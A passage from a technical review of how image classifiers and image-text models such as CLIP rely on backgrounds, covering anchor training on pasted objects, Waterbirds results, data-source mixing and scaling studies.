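If the image vector is nearly a sum of an object part and a background part, the zero-shot score for a class is too. The finding therefore supports the additive model for CLIP and SigLIP 2, but it doesn't show that the background part is small. Zaazou and Thomas take the finding as a sign that the background stays strongly encoded, which could explain errors caused by the scene. Larger encoders score no higher than smaller ones, so size does not seem to change how the two parts combine.

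The table lacks the baseline needed to interpret these scores. CLIP's image vectors all lie within a narrow cone, so any two of them are fairly similar. If unrelated images had a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another, a third unrelated image would score 0.58 on this measure, and at a similarity of 0.8 it would score 0.84. The image-text models' lead could come partly from a narrower cone.

The correction is possible for text encoders because Zaazou and Thomas also report the similarity between single words. In CLIP's Base text encoder, two words such as "bird" and "swamp" have an average cosine of 0.61, so an unrelated third phrase would score about 0.68. The phrase with both words scores 0.90. For BERT, a language model trained on text alone, the figures are 0.66, 0.72 and 0.79. So in CLIP, at least the captions combine almost additively.

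Supervised networks may also be additive where it matters, in their class scores, as Kirichenko and colleagues' ResNet-50 roughly was on Waterbirds. This is a weaker condition than additivity in the whole vector, because the parts need to add up only along the directions that the last layer uses.

### Exposure to random backgrounds

Zaazou and Thomas used the additive structure to remove the background part. Their control experiment separates the effect of exposure to new pairs from the effect of changing the training objective.

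1. They pasted each cut-out object onto many random backgrounds and averaged the vectors that a frozen encoder gave to these images. The object part survives the averaging, while the background parts blur into a common average that is the same for every class.
2. They trained a copy of the encoder to output this average vector, the anchor, whenever the same object appeared on a new random background.
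3. They froze the result and fitted a linear probe on Waterbirds, once with the usual 95% correlation between bird and background and once with 100%.

The control encoder trained on the same pasted images for the same amount of computation, so it had the same exposure to unusual pairs. It also had the target-class labels and trained on them with ordinary cross-entropy. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

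| Features under the linear probe | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Trained on pasted images with labels | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| Trained on pasted images with anchors | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

With the 100% correlation, exposure alone raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy by 47 points, and the anchors added 20 more. Exposure also reduced the background's influence on the features. Zaazou and Thomas measured how far a bird's average vector moves when the background switches between land and water, relative to the spread of the vectors. This distance fell from 30.4 in the original CLIP to 9.8 with exposure alone and 2.2 with anchors. At least in this setting, wider coverage works mostly by lowering the background's weight. This is an easy case because the birds and places come from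 the same collections as Waterbirds.

A test with vehicles suggests that learned pairs do not explain the whole gain. The pretraining objects were COCO vehicles, excluding trucks and motorbikes. The probe was then trained on real photographs in which every car was on grass and every truck was on water. Worst-group accuracy for telling cars from trucks was 30 points higher with the anchor-trained CLIP features than with the original ones, so the encoder had apparently learned something about vehicles in general. But CLIP's original web data no doubt contained trucks in many places, so trucks were missing only from the second round of training.

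An encoder can ignore the scene and still recognise objects poorly. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced the anchors with two arbitrary vectors, one for waterbirds and one for landbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on pasted test images like those in training but only 11.7% on real photographs. The encoder had lost much of its information about the objects. Anchor training also makes the encoder worse at recognising scenes, but this loss is milder.

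Larger encoders still did better after anchor training had removed most of the background's influence. Worst-group accuracy with the 100% correlation rose from 90.6% for CLIP's Base encoder to 93.7% for the Large and 94.0% for the Huge. Since little background influence was left, the obvious explanation is that the larger encoders gained stronger evidence from the object.

### Biased task data

Under the 100% correlation, probes on the original features perform poorly whatever the pretraining data. Zaazou and Thomas fitted the same probe to four CLIP Base encoders, trained on the LAION, OpenAI, MetaCLIP and DataComp collections, and worst-group accuracy was between 19.6% and 22.3% for all four. These collections differ in size and curation, and encoders trained on some of them gave quite different results on CounterAnimal.

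If every image with water in a probe's training set is labelled "waterbird", training gives the probe no incentive to put a low weight on water, even if the pretraining data contained many ducks on land. Cohen-Wang and colleagues argued similarly in 2024 that pretraining helps with extrapolation to inputs unlike the task's training data, but not with biases in that data.

Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining fits this division, since pretraining supplied most of the object evidence and the balanced images supplied the right weights.

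Pretraining data can matter again once the bias is reduced. After the control training on pasted images, the four encoders scored between 63.6% (DataComp) and 87.4% (OpenAI) on the worst group. With anchor training, their scores were again similar, at 91% to 92%.

### Why CLIP is robust

CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tried to find which difference explains CLIP's effective robustness. They considered the amount of data, the kind of data, captions during training, text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

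To isolate the effect of captions, Fang et al. (2022) recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They trained one ResNet-50 on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with class labels. On most of the shifted test sets, both kinds of model followed the same trend, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption-trained model with OpenAI's text encoder, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

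Of the five shifted test sets, only ObjectNet deliberately changes backgrounds, along with rotations and viewpoints. The caption model did slightly better on it than the general conclusion suggests, scoring 31.5% on ImageNet and 9.1% on ObjectNet. Label training on 30% of the photographs gave 29.3% and 6.0%, and on 40% it gave 33.8% and 7.9%, so a label-trained model as accurate as the caption model on ImageNet would score about 7% on ObjectNet. But when the captions were only templates such as "a photo of a drake", the caption model did worse, scoring 13.9% on ObjectNet against 15.8% for a label-trained model that was slightly less accurate on ImageNet. The differences are small, and at accuracies this low they are weak evidence about backgrounds.

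In the other main experiment, Fang and colleagues used SimCLR to pretrain a vision transformer on 14.8 million YFCC photographs without their captions. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million photographs whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the photographs and their captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

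Fang and colleagues varied the prompts in over a hundred experiments, which changed effective robustness only as much as mixing in random guesses would. Contrastive training on ImageNet photographs produced little or no effective robustness. For the amount of data, they relied on the earlier finding that training on a random part of a dataset moves a model along its trend line but not off it. They conclude that the kind of data explains almost all of CLIP's effective robustness.

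The evidence that the pictures matter more than the captions is good, but it leaves open which property of the pictures matters. Web collections contain more paintings, drawings, odd viewpoints and unusual places than ImageNet does, and two of the five test sets consist of sketches and artistic renditions. Wider coverage of backgrounds could explain a large or small part of the difference.

### Mixing sources of web data

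If coverage explained robustness, adding a second source of photographs should help, because the combined collection includes the pairs from both. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) with six sources of 5 to 15 million captioned images each, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on each.

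No pretraining source was best on every test set. Images from Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, Shutterstock did best on sketches, and all six sources followed the same trend line on ImageNetV2. The Reddit collection comes from 350 hand-picked forums devoted mostly to photographs, which may show objects in people's homes much as ObjectNet does. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether this explains the ObjectNet result.

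A model trained on 7.5 million Flickr images and 7.5 million LAION images followed a line between those of models trained on 15 million images from either source alone. Training on all 30 million images gave nearly the same line as training on the 15 million mixed images. As the proportion of images from one source increased, the line moved smoothly toward that source's line.

This follows if a model learns average correlations. Suppose one source has the 95% correlation of Waterbirds, so the best weight for the background is 2.94 in log-odds. In the other source, the background is unrelated to the object, and the best weight is 0. In an equal mixture, 72.5% of the objects are on their usual background, and the best weight is 0.97. The mixture is better than the biased source and worse than the unbiased one, and doubling its size doesn't change the best weight.

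Nguyen and colleagues prove a more general version for two classes and linear classifiers. On probit axes, the slope of the line is

slope = (cos(θ₂, θ) × ρ₂) ÷ (cos(θ₁, θ) × ρ₁)

where θ is the direction that separates the classes in the training data, θ₁ and θ₂ are the corresponding directions in the ordinary and shifted test sets, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how clearly each test set separates the classes. The number of training images cancels out. Mixing two sources averages their directions, weighted by the number of images, so the slope falls between the two original slopes.

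The mixing result fits the idea that models give backgrounds less weight better than the idea that they learned more object-background pairs. A model that only stored the pairs it saw in training should benefit from combining two collections, and these models didn't. But the most detailed mixing results, and the clearest differences between sources, are for sketches and artistic renditions, which don't involve places.

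The same theory predicts that filtering a noisy collection with a more robust model improves the result. LAION used CLIP as such a filter, keeping only image-caption pairs with a similarity of at least 0.3. The filtering model's robustness may matter a good deal for backgrounds. If a beach lowers CLIP's match between a photograph and the word "cow", the filter will discard cows on beaches more often than cows in fields. None of these studies measured whether this happens.

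### Removing images that resemble the test

The simplest kind of wider coverage would be near-copies of the test images, which CLIP's training data might contain. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity? (2023)* tests this by removing every training image that is more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own training images are, then training new models on the rest. These models did not lose significant accuracy and were still far more robust than ImageNet-trained models with the same standard accuracy.

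Near-copies are therefore not the main reason for CLIP's robustness. Wider training coverage could still explain it, because removing the photographs most similar to one of a cow on a beach leaves many others of cows on beaches. The tests were also designed for ImageNet models, and the background is at most one of several things that change in them.

### Model size against data size

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of scale more directly in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, though mostly on disturbances other than backgrounds. They tested 36 models, with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, on six kinds of image change, including altered colours, overlaid geometric patterns, blur and artistic renditions. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that a model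 gets wrong after the change.

Fitted separately, a tenfold increase in model size lowered the average success rate by 13.4 points and a tenfold increase in data lowered it by 3.2. Larger models usually have more data, with a correlation of 0.59 in this set, so Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted the two together:

success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 × log₁₀(parameters)

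At a fixed size, ten times more data now lowers the rate by only half a point.

The 36 models also differ in architecture, training method and curation, so this is far from a matched comparison. Their parameter counts aren't fully comparable either, because CLIP's count includes its text encoder. A CLIP model with the same Base image encoder as a supervised transformer therefore appears about 70% larger.

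Only one of the six changes concerns the background. Zimmerli and colleagues used a detector to cut out the object in each of 2,055 ImageNet photographs, then placed it on solid black or on two kinds of computer-generated noise. Their detailed results include some models of the same size trained on different data.

| Model | Training images | Black background | Continuous noise |
|---|---|---|---|
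| CLIP ViT-L/14, MetaCLIP | 400 million | 20.5% | 27.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, MetaCLIP | 2.5 billion | 19.0% | 24.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DFN-2B | 2 billion | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| BEiTv2 Base, ImageNet only | 1.2 million | 9.8% | 61.1% |
| BEiTv2 Base, also fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 10.8% | 23.9% |

Between the two MetaCLIP models, about six times more data lowered the rate by 1.5 points on black backgrounds and 3.5 on noise. That is roughly 2 and 4 points for a tenfold increase, several times the half point in the combined fit. Training on the filtered DFN-2B collection gave better results than training on the larger MetaCLIP one. Additional fine-tuning on ImageNet-21k cut the rate on noise by more than half for BEiTv2, a transformer pretrained on masked images, but had no effect on black. Data can evidently matter much more for one unfamiliar background than for another.

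Larger models may still use the background, despite the strong effect of size. Black and noise backgrounds do not suggest a wrong class, so this test measures how well a model tolerates strange surroundings. The success rate also falls whenever a model gets more evidence from the object.

### How the predictions fare

If models improve by using stronger evidence from the object, both accuracies should rise while the log-odds gap stays the same. Most comparisons of ordinary models show this pattern. It held for Xiao and colleagues' nine-class networks, whose log-odds gap did not shrink with four times the data, and it roughly held for CLIP models of increasing size on CounterAnimal.

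In the ImageNet-9 tests, background-only accuracy rose with ordinary accuracy, and among Bersch and colleagues' 35 models, the newer families scored highest on empty scenes. Models that gave backgrounds less weight would be expected to score lower on such tests. Better models therefore still associate scenes with objects, though some may use that association less when the object is visible. The background's weight drops clearly only in certain cases, mainly when researchers break the link between object and scene in the training images, as Zaazou and Thomas did, or as Ryali and colleagues did by swapping backgrounds in contrastive training.

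In matched comparisons of model size on misleading backgrounds, Sarridis and colleagues found no reliable gain from larger models on UrbanCars. They also linked larger and curated datasets to better results, but their study can't show whether the benefit extends to object-background pairs missing from those datasets.

Only that last prediction would separate learned pairs from the other two explanations, and none of these studies tested it at web scale. To test it, researchers could remove one kind of pair from a captioned collection, such as every image of a cow on a beach, while keeping cows in other places and other animals on beaches, and then retrain the model. If the retrained model lost accuracy only on cows on beaches, learned pairs would explain much of the model's robustness. If it lost almost no accuracy, it must have learned to separate cows from their surroundings in general.
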